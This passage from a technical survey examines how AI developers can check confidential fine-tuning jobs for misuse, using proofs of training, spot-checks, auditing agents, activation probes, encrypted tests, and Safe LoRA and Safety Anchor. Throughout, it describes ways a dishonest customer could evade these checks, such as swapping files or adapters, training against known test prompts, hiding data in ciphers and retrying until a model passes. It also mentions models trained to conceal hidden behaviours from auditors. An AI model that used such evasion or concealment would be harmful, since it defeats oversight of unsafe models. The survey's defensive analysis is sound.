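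*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced property attestation, in which a company that has trained a model demonstrates a property of the training data to a buyer or regulator without showing them the data. The paper's examples are statistical, such as the proportion of women in a set of census records.

The trainer splits each number in its data and in the model's starting weights into two secret shares, and sends one share to each of two servers run by independent companies. The servers count the records that have the attribute and compare the proportion with the required one. They then train the model again on the same shares. The buyer receives both shares of the comparison's result and of the retrained model, and checks that the retrained model gives the same answers as the one the trainer delivered.

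Because the servers use the same shares for the count and the training, the trainer can't have them check one dataset and train on another. The trainer could submit an invented dataset, but its own model would then not match the retrained one. The trainer must not run either server, because it could then change that server's piece of the verdict, as a dishonest customer could in SecP-Tuning.

The models in these tests are tiny. The one for census records has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Retraining took between 18 and 35 minutes, depending on the dataset, and generated between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, while counting the records generated only 0.01 gigabytes. The buyer computes almost nothing because it only adds up the pieces, but it has to trust that the servers followed the protocol and didn't collude.

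Duddu and colleagues also tried a method that avoids cryptography and takes less computation. The buyer trains a classifier to judge from a model's first layer whether the training data had the required proportion. This worked well for extreme proportions but badly for intermediate ones. When wrong acceptances were limited to 5%, the classifier accepted only 12% of the models that had been trained on census data with 30% to 50% women. One of their solutions is to adjust the classifier so that it rejects few honest trainers, then spot-check a random sample of the models it accepts by repeating the test cryptographically.

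### Spot-checking a training file

A developer could apply the same idea to the examples in a single file. The customer commits to the file, the developer picks some examples at random, and the customer reveals only those. The commitment prevents the customer from replacing a harmful example after learning that the developer has picked it.

Suppose a file has N examples, of which h are harmful, and the developer opens k of them. The chance of finding at least one harmful example is

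1 − C(N − h, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from N. With 10,000 examples, 10 of them harmful, and 100 opened, each harmful example has a 99% chance of staying closed. The chance that all ten stay closed is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the developer finds at least one only 9.6% of the time.

| Examples opened, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one if 10 are harmful | Chance of finding one if 100 are harmful |
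|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 63.6% |
| 300 | 26.3% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2,590 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten harmful examples, the developer would have to read about 2,590 discharge letters, more than a quarter of the hospital's file. Few hospitals would consider the fine-tuning confidential if the developer read that many. Ten is a realistic number of harmful examples because a small number can weaken a model's refusals.

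These figures also assume that the reader recognises every harmful example. A reader who recognised only half of them would have a 75% chance, instead of 95%, of finding one among the 2,590.

Spot-checks are more useful against a customer who lies about the whole file. If every example were harmful, opening one would expose the file, so a dishonest customer has to hide harmful examples among many harmless ones.

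The developer could also keep the sampled examples hidden and run a large classifier on them inside the protocol. With the 70-billion-weight classifier from the earlier estimate, checking 2,590 random examples would add about 43% to the computation needed for training. That is about ten times as much as rechecking only the examples that a smaller classifier scored as most suspicious, so random sampling makes sense mainly when the smaller classifier can't be trusted to rank the examples.

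### ZkAudit

Duddu and colleagues chose secret sharing partly because they knew of no efficient zero-knowledge proof for the backward pass of training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents one for small neural networks. The system, ZkAudit, needs no outside servers, and anyone can check its proofs.

The trainer first publishes a commitment to every training example. Public random numbers, which the trainer can't choose, determine the order in which it uses the examples. For each batch, the trainer proves that it calculated the new weights correctly from the committed data and the previous weights. At the end it publishes a commitment to the finished model.

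A user can then propose an audit function. The trainer runs it on the same hidden data and weights and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. The trainer can refuse a function that would reveal too much, such as one that prints the training data.

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the trainer has to scale up its decimals and round them. Earlier systems rounded down, which can wipe out the small changes that training depends on. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the ZkAudit trainer shows that

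2a + c = 2c × b + r

where r is at least 0 and less than 2c. If a = 7 and c = 4, the right answer is 2, and the equation becomes 18 = 8 × 2 + 2. A trainer who claimed that the answer was 1 would need r = 10, which is too large. In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rounding down instead of to the nearest number lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights, and on a film recommender with about a million. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For the recommender, proving took between 3 and 24 seconds and checking about 6 milliseconds. At the highest precision, the image classifiers were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with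 ordinary training. The researchers estimated the costs of proving complete training runs rather than generating all the proofs.

Their copyright audit comes closest to a misuse check. It proves that every image in the training set differs sufficiently from a copyright holder's image, based on features extracted from both. The audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. A developer could replace the similarity test with a content classifier, and the proof would then show that every example had passed the classifier.

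Nobody has tested ZkAudit on text, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also warn that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data.

### zkLoRA

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended proofs of training to large language models. Their system, also known as VeriLoRA, proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update were computed correctly. It hides the training examples, the base model's weights and the adapter from whoever checks the proof.

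The trainer proves a matrix multiplication by expressing the matrices as polynomials and showing that the polynomials agree at random points, much as Arc does for committed data. This doesn't work for functions such as softmax, so for those the trainer shows that its results appear in a public table.

Suppose the function is x² + 1 and the table contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 10). After the trainer has committed to its results, a random number is chosen, say 100, and each pair is replaced by its output times 100 plus its input. The table becomes 201, 502 and 1003. A trainer who falsely claimed that an input of 2 gave 6 would get 602, which isn't in the table. The trainer proves that all its numbers are in the table without revealing which ones it used. The real tables have 65,536 entries, and each softmax input is split across five tables.

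Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights on a single A100 data-centre GPU. For a batch of one example, generating the proof took 122 seconds with the smallest model and 249 seconds with the slowest. The trainer also had to commit to the intermediate results, which took 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

If every example took that long, one pass through 10,000 examples would take 32 days with the smallest model and 93 days with the slowest. That is slow, but these models are far larger than any that researchers have trained entirely under encryption. The data is readable during training and hidden only in the proof.

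The code for zkLoRA is public, so other researchers can test these figures. However, the procedure takes its batches from the training data without proving that they come from a dataset fixed beforehand. A customer could have one file checked for misuse, train on another, and still produce a valid proof of the training.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) aim to close this gap. Before training, the trainer publishes commitments to the base model and the dataset, along with a hash of the training rules, which include the learning rate, the adapter size, and limits on how many examples of each kind the trainer may use.

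To commit to the dataset, the trainer hashes every example together with labels for its source, licence and policy category. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, makes it easy to prove that an example belongs to the dataset. With 10,000 examples, the trainer needs only about 14 other hashes to connect an example to the final hash.

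For each training step, the trainer proves that the batch came from this dataset and that it calculated the update according to the rules. It can keep its choice of examples secret or derive it from a public random seed, which lets others reconstruct it. The trainer then combines these proofs into one short proof for the finished model.

The proof also covers the limits. One policy allows 600 medical examples in each pass through the data, so a trainer that used 601 examples labelled "medical" couldn't produce a valid proof. But the proof only counts labels. A harmful example labelled "general" would count towards that category's limit of 12,000, and the proof would still be valid. Akgül and colleagues mention counters for toxic content as a possible extension, but these would first need a way to identify toxic examples.

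They report that proving a step took 16.8 seconds with an adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in one thin matrix and eight rows in the other) and texts of 2,048 tokens, and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. Combining the proofs of 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and checking the final proof of about 4 megabytes took 181 milliseconds on a laptop. Perplexity was 2% to 3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. They found no violations of the limits, and proofs failed when they deliberately changed the learning rate.

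These figures warrant caution. The description of the experiments omits the base model's name and size, and a proving time means little without them. If a step covers the stated batch of 64 examples, the trainer needs about 0.26 seconds per example. That is more than 400 times as fast as zkLoRA with its smallest model, and the two to four GPUs used here can't explain the difference. The number of steps is also puzzling, because one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the reported proof for one pass covers 10,000.

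Akgül and colleagues write that they release scripts and build files, but their description of the experiments does not say where to find them. It is unclear whether the code is available elsewhere or whether anyone has reproduced the results. Until someone reproduces them, the design is more useful than the timings.

### What each system proves

| System | Correct training | Declared source | Harmless content |
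|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Yes, if the two servers are honest | No | No |
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Yes | No, but it fixes the dataset | Not so far; it would need a classifier as the audit function |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Yes, according to its developers | Only if the source labels are true | No |

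Correct training matters for preventing misuse mainly because it links a tuned model to the data it was trained on. If a customer trains the model on its own machines, a developer or hosting company needs this link to know that a check on the data applies to the finished model. If the developer trains the model on encrypted data, it already knows the training is correct and only has to confirm that the customer submitted the file that passed the check.

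A commitment alone doesn't prove where the data came from, because the customer writes the source label. The source itself would have to authenticate the data. For example, a hospital's record system could digitally sign each discharge letter when a doctor files it. The hospital could then prove that every training example came from a letter with a valid signature, without revealing any of the letters. It would also have to prove that it had turned the letters into prompts and answers correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues make a similar point about audits of social media companies, which need separate proofs that the input data is genuine and that the company prepared it properly.

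This could be a useful check against misuse, because discharge letters filed by doctors are unlikely to contain instructions for making weapons. Someone the developer trusts must vouch for the record system, but doesn't have to read the individual letters. The check wouldn't work for customers who write their own training examples, since no independent source could sign them. A genuine source also doesn't guarantee a safe result, as Qi and colleagues showed in tests with the Dolly collection.

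To prove that the examples themselves are harmless, the customer must either run a classifier inside the proof or have a trusted party read and label them. The trusted party could be an outside reviewer, as in an appeal. Its signed labels would make the limits in Verifiable Fine-Tuning meaningful, because the developer could then set the limit for harmful examples to zero.

A classifier requires more computation, but nobody has to read the data. Liao and colleagues cite a system called zkGPT that can produce a proof of one run of GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights, in under 25 seconds. If a classifier of that size took 25 seconds per example, proving its results for 10,000 examples would take 2.9 days on one machine, which is much faster than proving the training with zkLoRA. Several machines could also share the work.

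### Who is able to make the proof

In ZkAudit, zkLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the prover has to know everything that the proof hides from others. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines has both the weights and the data, so it can prove the whole training run. A company that hosts tuned models could demand such a proof before accepting a model, but the customer could run the model on its own hardware instead.

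With a closed model, the developer has the base weights and the customer has the data, so neither alone can prove the training. The two servers in Duddu and colleagues' system can, because they work on pieces of both the weights and the data. In a homomorphic design like that of Rho and colleagues, the developer does the training, and the customer would only have to prove that the classifier approved every example and that it encrypted and uploaded those same examples. The second proof would add to the computation, and none of these four systems includes it.

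The customer also needs a copy of the classifier to make the proof. A dishonest customer could then test any number of files on its own machine and submit only one that passed. The developer would see the valid proof but not the failed attempts.

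## Testing the finished model without seeing its training data

OpenAI and Microsoft test tuned models before deployment, and these tests don't require reading the customer's training file. But a test catches far fewer harmful models when the tester knows nothing about the training data. If the tuned model is also encrypted or secret-shared, even a simple test becomes slow.

### An auditing agent

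Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, replaced the fixed test with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that chooses what to examine. This auditing agent can view training examples one at a time or request a summary of the whole file. It can give the base and tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It can also write short programs and run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions as a benchmark, unchanged or adapted to something it found in the file.

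At the end of an audit, the agent gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved appropriately throughout, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks every model whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more harmful models but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives).

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight harmful and five harmless. They chose attacks whose training examples look harmless individually, and all eight had got past the existing safeguards. They audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected the harmful models in 56.2% of audits, with a false positive rate of 1%. It detected each of the eight at least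 once.

An audit that used only the training file and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and then did its own investigation, the detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

### How much depends on reading the data

Egler and colleagues also measured how well the agent did with fewer tools.

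| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
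| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A confidential service could use only the methods in the first two rows. At a 1% false positive rate, the better one catches about a third as many harmful models as the full set of tools, and at 5% it catches about half as many.

The 5% column is more reliable. Each row uses only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single false alarm makes up the whole 1%, and one or two harmless models with very high scores can greatly change the 1% result. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run programs, its detection rate was 4.2% at 1% false positives but 59.5% at 5%.

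No row tests the questions and the benchmark together without the data, so an agent that can't see the file might do somewhat better than 29.4%. Questions alone achieved almost nothing because the agent lacked the information to choose useful ones. The adapted benchmark also depends on clues from the file. A hospital could honestly describe its expected prompts to the agent, but a customer hiding misuse would leave out the details the agent needs.

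If ten of a developer's 1,000 jobs were harmful, the full agent, at a 1% false positive rate, would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about ten harmless jobs. The standard benchmark alone would catch two and also wrongly flag about ten, so only about one in six of its flags would be correct.

Some of the false alarms had a basis in the model's behavior. A model tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally complied with harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent. Others came from misreading the training file, as when the agent gave high scores to a harmless model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. A test that doesn't use the file would avoid that mistake, which might be a small advantage for a hospital.

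### Detectors that don't need the file

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built CIFR, a benchmark for testing defences against customers who hide harmful content in coded text. They tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on harmless tasks, such as general chat and predicting what proteins do, and on seven attacks. Their own defence is a probe, a very simple classifier applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The probe uses one layer's activations at the last token of a prompt to score, from 0 to 1, how likely the prompt is to be harmful.

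The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of the harmful prompts in each attack, including three attacks that the researchers had left out of its training. OpenAI's Moderation API detected at most 0.2% in any attack. A Claude model instructed to watch for coded text did well on most attacks but detected only 45.8% in the attack where it did worst.

The probe can be used without the customer's training data, but it needs the model's activations every time someone uses the model. The developer also has to train the probe on its own harmful and harmless models. When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on coded text, but adding a single family of codes to the training improved it a lot. They haven't tested it against attackers who know about the probe and adapt.

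The probe is therefore more suited to monitoring use than to testing a finished model, because in a test the developer already knows that its prompts are harmful and wants to find out whether the model refuses them. But the probe would take little extra computation under encryption. One of the methods in *HE-Guardrail* also works on the activations of a single layer, and it needed only about 5 gigabytes of extra memory. That method stopped almost no attacks, so the low overhead is useful only if a better probe, perhaps one like Youstra and colleagues', works equally well on encrypted activations.

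*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) comes closer to what a confidential service needs. It describes an audit for poisoned tasks, which are tasks on which someone has trained the model to give biased content. The auditor sends prompts to the base model and the tuned model and compares their next-token probabilities. The first stage, which looks for the poisoned task, can work with just the five most likely tokens at each position. The auditor needs no training data, weights or activations. However, the auditor has to start with a list of candidate tasks, and the method assumes the poisoned one is on it. A developer could make such a list for common kinds of misuse, but it would miss a task nobody had thought of.

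*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden behaviours. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to keep it hidden. The training method systematically affected how hard a model was to audit. Detection rates from one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to detecting hidden behaviour in a customer's model that was trained differently, and a developer that can't see the data won't know which method the customer chose.

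### What a passed test shows

If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of all prompts of some kind, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen prompts of that kind without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing a test of 300 prompts with no failures. If a model does pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a test of n prompts, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts.

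The limit is much weaker for a single category. Qi and colleagues' benchmark has 330 prompts, so passing all of them puts the overall failure rate below 0.9%. But each of its 11 categories has only 30 prompts, so the limit for any one category is 9.5%. Getting below 1% in each of OpenAI's 13 categories would take 299 prompts per category, or 3,887 in total.

These limits also assume that the grader recognises every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, a clean pass on 300 prompts only shows that the true rate is below about 2%. Even a rate of 1% is not especially low for a model that anyone can question repeatedly, because someone who sends it 300 such prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

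Customers can also make several attempts. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could change how often a tuned model complied with unsafe requests. Suppose a customer submits ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests each on 300 fresh prompts. Each version has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that allows retries therefore needs longer tests or a limit on attempts.

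Test results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, because a fine-tuned model can behave well on those and badly on others. For example, a test in English doesn't show how the model responds to requests in Kashmiri, even if the test is made ten times as long.

### Running the test on an encrypted model

When the tuned model is encrypted or secret-shared, the test prompts have to go through the same protocol as the customer's prompts. The parties must then either score the answers inside the protocol or jointly decrypt them.

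A reasonable test might use 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, with a 100-token reply to each prompt. That makes 100,000 new tokens, and a chat model has to generate each reply one token at a time. The table uses published speeds and assumes the replies run one after another.

| System | Model | Time per token | Time for 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (MPC, three servers) | LLaMA-7B | About 5 minutes | 347 days |
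| Cachemir (HE) | Llama-3-8B | Under 100 seconds | Up to 116 days |
| AR-HE (HE, with the whole writing process under encryption) | GPT-2 small | 544 seconds | 630 days |

The figure for PUMA comes from *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security measures for hosted models. Zhang and colleagues list 200 seconds per token, which would shorten the test to 231 days. BumbleBee needs only two parties but is slower. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes per token for it, and Zhang and colleagues give nearly 14.

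*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) gets its speed partly by storing encrypted results for earlier tokens, so the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sped up this kind of generation by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.1 by switching to a second encryption scheme for some of the awkward functions. Even if the full gain applied here, the test would still take about 55 days.

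All of these times are probably too low for a tuned model. In Cachemir and ROSETTA, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, but an encrypted adapter adds multiplications between two ciphertexts, which are slower.

Writing the replies takes most of the time, so the developer could save a lot by scoring only the first token, which the model produces after a single pass over the prompt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, one pass over 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on an H100 GPU. At that rate, the passes for 1,000 prompts would take 4.2 days, compared with about 120 days for the passes and full replies together.

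The prompts are independent, so the developer can run them on many GPUs at once. With 100 GPUs, the full test would take 29 hours and the first-token test about one hour. If each reply uses one GPU and a GPU-hour costs $3, the full test would cost about $8,600 and the first-token test about $300. Even the first-token test would cost more than twice as much as Egler and colleagues' average fine-tuning job.

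The first token is weak evidence, because the opening of a reply doesn't settle what comes after it. The developer could get more out of a single pass by supplying an opening itself and measuring how probable the tuned model finds it. It would do this once for a refusal and once for a compliant answer, and compute

s = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(compliance | prompt)

If the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the compliant opening 0.001, s is about 6.4. If the tuned model gives them 0.01 and 0.2, s falls to −3.0, a clear sign that the model has become more willing to comply. With openings of up to 28 tokens, each prompt would take two passes, so all 1,000 would take 8.5 days on one GPU. The method would work badly for a model that always answers in an unusual format. A model trained on discharge letters, for example, might begin every reply with "Dear Dr", whether or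 not it was about to refuse.

Testing under MPC is already practical for small classifiers. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports 3.0 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens with BERT-large, a model about the size of the one in SecP-Tuning. A test with 1,000 texts of that length would take 50 minutes and generate 2.4 terabytes of traffic. Generating the 37 terabytes of key material beforehand would take about 41 minutes more.

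An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose code outsiders can verify and whose memory the operator can't read. Using one would avoid most of the computational overhead for larger models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which enclaves added less than 7% to the running time. An auditing agent inside an enclave could also read the training file and release only a risk score, which would recover the detections lost when the file is hidden. However, the customer would have to trust the hardware maker instead of relying on cryptography alone.

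### Keeping the test prompts secret

A customer who knows the test prompts can train the model to refuse exactly those. The model would then pass every time, but the limit of 3/n would not be valid, because it applies only if the prompts are a random sample and the model has not been trained specifically to handle them. A published benchmark is therefore a poor choice for a final test. The developer should draw new prompts from a large private pool for each test.

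In a homomorphic design, the developer can encrypt its prompts with the customer's public key and keep the ciphertexts on its own server, so the customer never receives them. But if the customer has to decrypt each token before the server can produce the next, it sees the replies and can guess the prompts. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents AR-HE (last row of the table above), in which the server picks each token and feeds it back into the model under encryption, so the customer stays offline until the reply is complete. For Llama-3-8B, refreshing the ciphertexts alone would take a projected 0.44 hours per token, or about five years for the whole test.

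The customer still has to decrypt the result. The developer could hide the result from the customer by adding a random number before decryption. If there were three failures and the random number was 58, the customer would see 61 and send it back, and the developer would subtract 58 to get three. But a customer who suspects three failures can subtract three and return 58, and the developer will then see zero failures. The customer also can't be sure what it is decrypting, which is true of any encrypted verdict.

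Splitting the key between the two sides, so that neither can decrypt alone, wouldn't remove that uncertainty. A secret-sharing protocol that detects tampering would avoid both problems, because it can give the developer only the number of failures.

The customer also has reason to worry about secret prompts. A dishonest developer could ask the model to complete "Anna Meyer was admitted with", and a model that had memorised her letter might do so. If the developer receives only the number of failures, it learns very little from such a question. If the parties decrypt the full replies, the developer can grade them with the best model it has, but it might also see patient details. As with misuse classifiers, an independent body could approve the pool of prompts in advance without showing it to the customer.

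### Testing the model that people will use

A customer could also have a harmless adapter tested and then use a harmful one. This is difficult in Rho and colleagues' design, because the developer keeps the encrypted adapter on its own server and can use the same ciphertext for the test and every later request.

With SecP-Tuning, the customer holds the soft prompt and could use a different one after the test. To prevent this, the servers would have to store the pieces of the tested prompt and add them to every later request. If the customer ran one of the servers, the parties would also need a commitment to the prompt, like those Arc uses for training data.

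In Frery and colleagues' design, the customer has the whole adapter. The developer could test the adapter without seeing it by reversing the roles in Zhang and colleagues' method. The developer would run the base model on its own prompts and send encrypted intermediate numbers to the customer, who would apply the adapter without seeing the prompts. Only the developer could decrypt the replies.

Zhang and colleagues report 1.61 seconds per token when their system processes 1,000 tokens together, which would suit a test that generates 1,000 replies in parallel. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take 45 hours. The test is much faster because only the adapter's share of the computation runs under encryption. But the customer could still apply a different adapter during the test from the one it plans to use. To rule this out, the customer would have to commit to an adapter and prove that it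 used that adapter in the test and in every later reply.

The test also has to use the same version of the computation as the finished service. Approximations made under encryption can change the answers, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* reports steps at which an encrypted model chose a different token than the unencrypted model did. One different token early in a reply can change everything after it. If the developer later improves the approximations or updates the base model, it has to pay to run the test again.

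## Limiting what fine-tuning can change: Safe LoRA, Safety Anchor and hardened base models

A developer that can't read a customer's data can still limit what the data does to the model. It can correct the adapter after training, add a penalty during training that preserves the model's refusals, or make the base model harder to corrupt before any customer fine-tunes it. Researchers have published defences of all three kinds that don't require anyone to read the training examples. These defences were designed for ordinary services, so a confidential service would have to run them on hidden values, which is much easier for some than for others.

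### Correcting the adapter after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two versions of the same model, an aligned one that has gone through safety training and an unaligned one that hasn't. Meta publishes both for its Llama models, and the developer of a closed model has both anyway. For each weight matrix, the method subtracts one version from the other:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

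V contains everything that instruction tuning and safety training changed. Hsu and colleagues assume that an adapter damages safety when it changes the model in directions that have little to do with V. They therefore build a matrix C that keeps the directions found in V and suppresses the others:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The corrected adapter is C(AB).

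Correcting every layer would also remove some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. The method therefore measures how similar each adapter is to its corrected version:

similarity = ⟨AB, C(AB)⟩ / (‖AB‖ × ‖C(AB)‖)

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding the results. The corrected adapter replaces the original only if the similarity is below a threshold τ.

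Suppose V has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). Then ‖V‖ is 1, and C has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). If A is the column (2, −1) and B is the row (1, 3), AB has the rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3), and C(AB) has the rows (0.24, 0.72) and (0.32, 0.96). The similarity between AB and C(AB) is 0.18. This is below 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used in one of their tests, so C(AB) would replace AB. If A were (2, 1) instead, the similarity would be 0.89 and the adapter would stay unchanged.

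C is a fast substitute for the textbook projection formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. It took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2 and gave better results. When V is square and invertible, the textbook formula equals the identity matrix and leaves every adapter unchanged. C avoids this, but it also changes the size of the adapter. If the entries of V are small enough, correcting a layer nearly deletes its adapter.

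Hsu and colleagues tested the method with Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, counting every answer that contained no refusal phrase.

| Model and training data | Not refused before tuning | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 |
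| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4 → 49.0 |

The task score for the summaries measures their overlap with a reference summary, out of 100. The other rows use MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10. The paper gives two slightly different starting values for Llama-3.

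The summaries are the most informative case because the model learned something useful from the customer's data. Llama-2 scored only 34 before tuning, so Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of the improvement, and it corrected just seven of the 64 adapted matrices to do so. But the model still failed to refuse 29 of the 330 instructions, compared with 10 before tuning.

For the purely harmful files, the researchers corrected every layer. Llama-2's refusals and MT-Bench score returned almost exactly to their values before tuning, as they would if the correction had removed the adapter. That is a good result for a harmful file, but the same correction could undo an honest customer's fine-tuning.

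*CSULoRA* (2026) uses a different formula to calculate a corrected adapter from the same pair of models. It reports fewer successful attacks than earlier methods of this kind when a small share of the training examples is harmful.

### Correcting an adapter that nobody can read

Safe LoRA's correction is linear, so C(AB) = (CA)B and the server only has to correct A. In the example, CA is the column (0.24, 0.32), and multiplying it by the row (1, 3) gives the same matrix as before.

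For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter with eight columns, computing CA takes 134 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for multiplying C by the full AB. Running eight tokens through that matrix once also takes 134 million, and the server only has to compute CA at the end of training.

In Rho and colleagues' homomorphic design, the developer knows C and has the encrypted A on its server. It can therefore multiply an unencrypted matrix by an encrypted one, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted matrices.

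With secret sharing, each server can correct its own piece. Suppose one server holds (7, 4) and the other holds (−5, −5), which add up to A = (2, −1). The first server multiplies its piece by C and gets (4.44, 5.92), and the second gets (−4.2, −5.6). These add up to (0.24, 0.32), the correct CA, and the servers exchanged no messages. But both servers have to know C, which contains information about the developer's weights. If the customer runs one of the servers, the developer would have to secret-share C as well, and the servers would then have to exchange messages to do the multiplication.

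The threshold rule is harder to run on hidden values, because it involves products of hidden numbers, square roots, a division and a comparison. The protocol can avoid the roots and the division. For this C, ⟨AB, C(AB)⟩ is never negative, so both sides of the rule can be squared:

⟨AB, C(AB)⟩² < τ² × ‖AB‖² × ‖C(AB)‖²

In the example, the left side is 1.6² = 2.56 and the right side is 0.1225 × 50 × 1.6 = 9.8, so the adapter needs correcting.

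That still leaves one comparison for every adapted matrix. Two servers with secret shares could do all 64 comparisons in the same seven exchanges, then use hidden bits to choose between A and CA, much as Xie and colleagues discard faulty training steps. The bits should stay hidden because a developer that knew which layers needed correcting would learn something about the data. Under CKKS the comparison is only approximate, so a layer close to the threshold would get a mixture of A and CA.

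The developer could avoid comparisons by deciding in advance which layers to correct, but the right choice depends on the model. Hsu and colleagues got the best balance between safety and task performance by correcting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3. Correcting more layers tended to lower the task score.

### Keeping refusals in place during training

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the training. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the final hidden state h, and scores each possible next token by multiplying h by that token's vector. A tuned model can begin a harmful answer only if its h has moved away from the vectors of refusal tokens, so the penalty discourages that movement.

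Before training, the developer runs a few high-risk queries of its own, called anchors, through the base model and stores the hidden state h_ref for each. Training then minimises

customer's loss + λ × average of ‖h − h_ref‖² over the anchors

Suppose h has only two entries, and the base model produces h_ref = (3, 1) for one anchor. Let "I", the start of a refusal, have the vector (1, 0) and "Sure" the vector (0, 1). Their scores are then 3 and 1, which give "I" a probability of 88% if these are the only two tokens. If harmful examples moved h to (1, 3), "Sure" would have the 88% probability instead. But the squared distance between the two states is 8, so with λ = 50, the value Lu and colleagues used, the penalty would be 400. Fitting the harmful examples is unlikely to reduce the rest of the loss by that much.

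The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 passes over each dataset. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, except the general instructions, which had 700, and a tenth of the examples were harmful. A moderation model judged the responses.

| Customer's task | Harmful responses, without → with the penalty | Task accuracy, without → with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.8% → 5.8% | 94.6% → 94.2% |
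| News topics | 69.7% → 5.1% | 91.0% → 90.1% |
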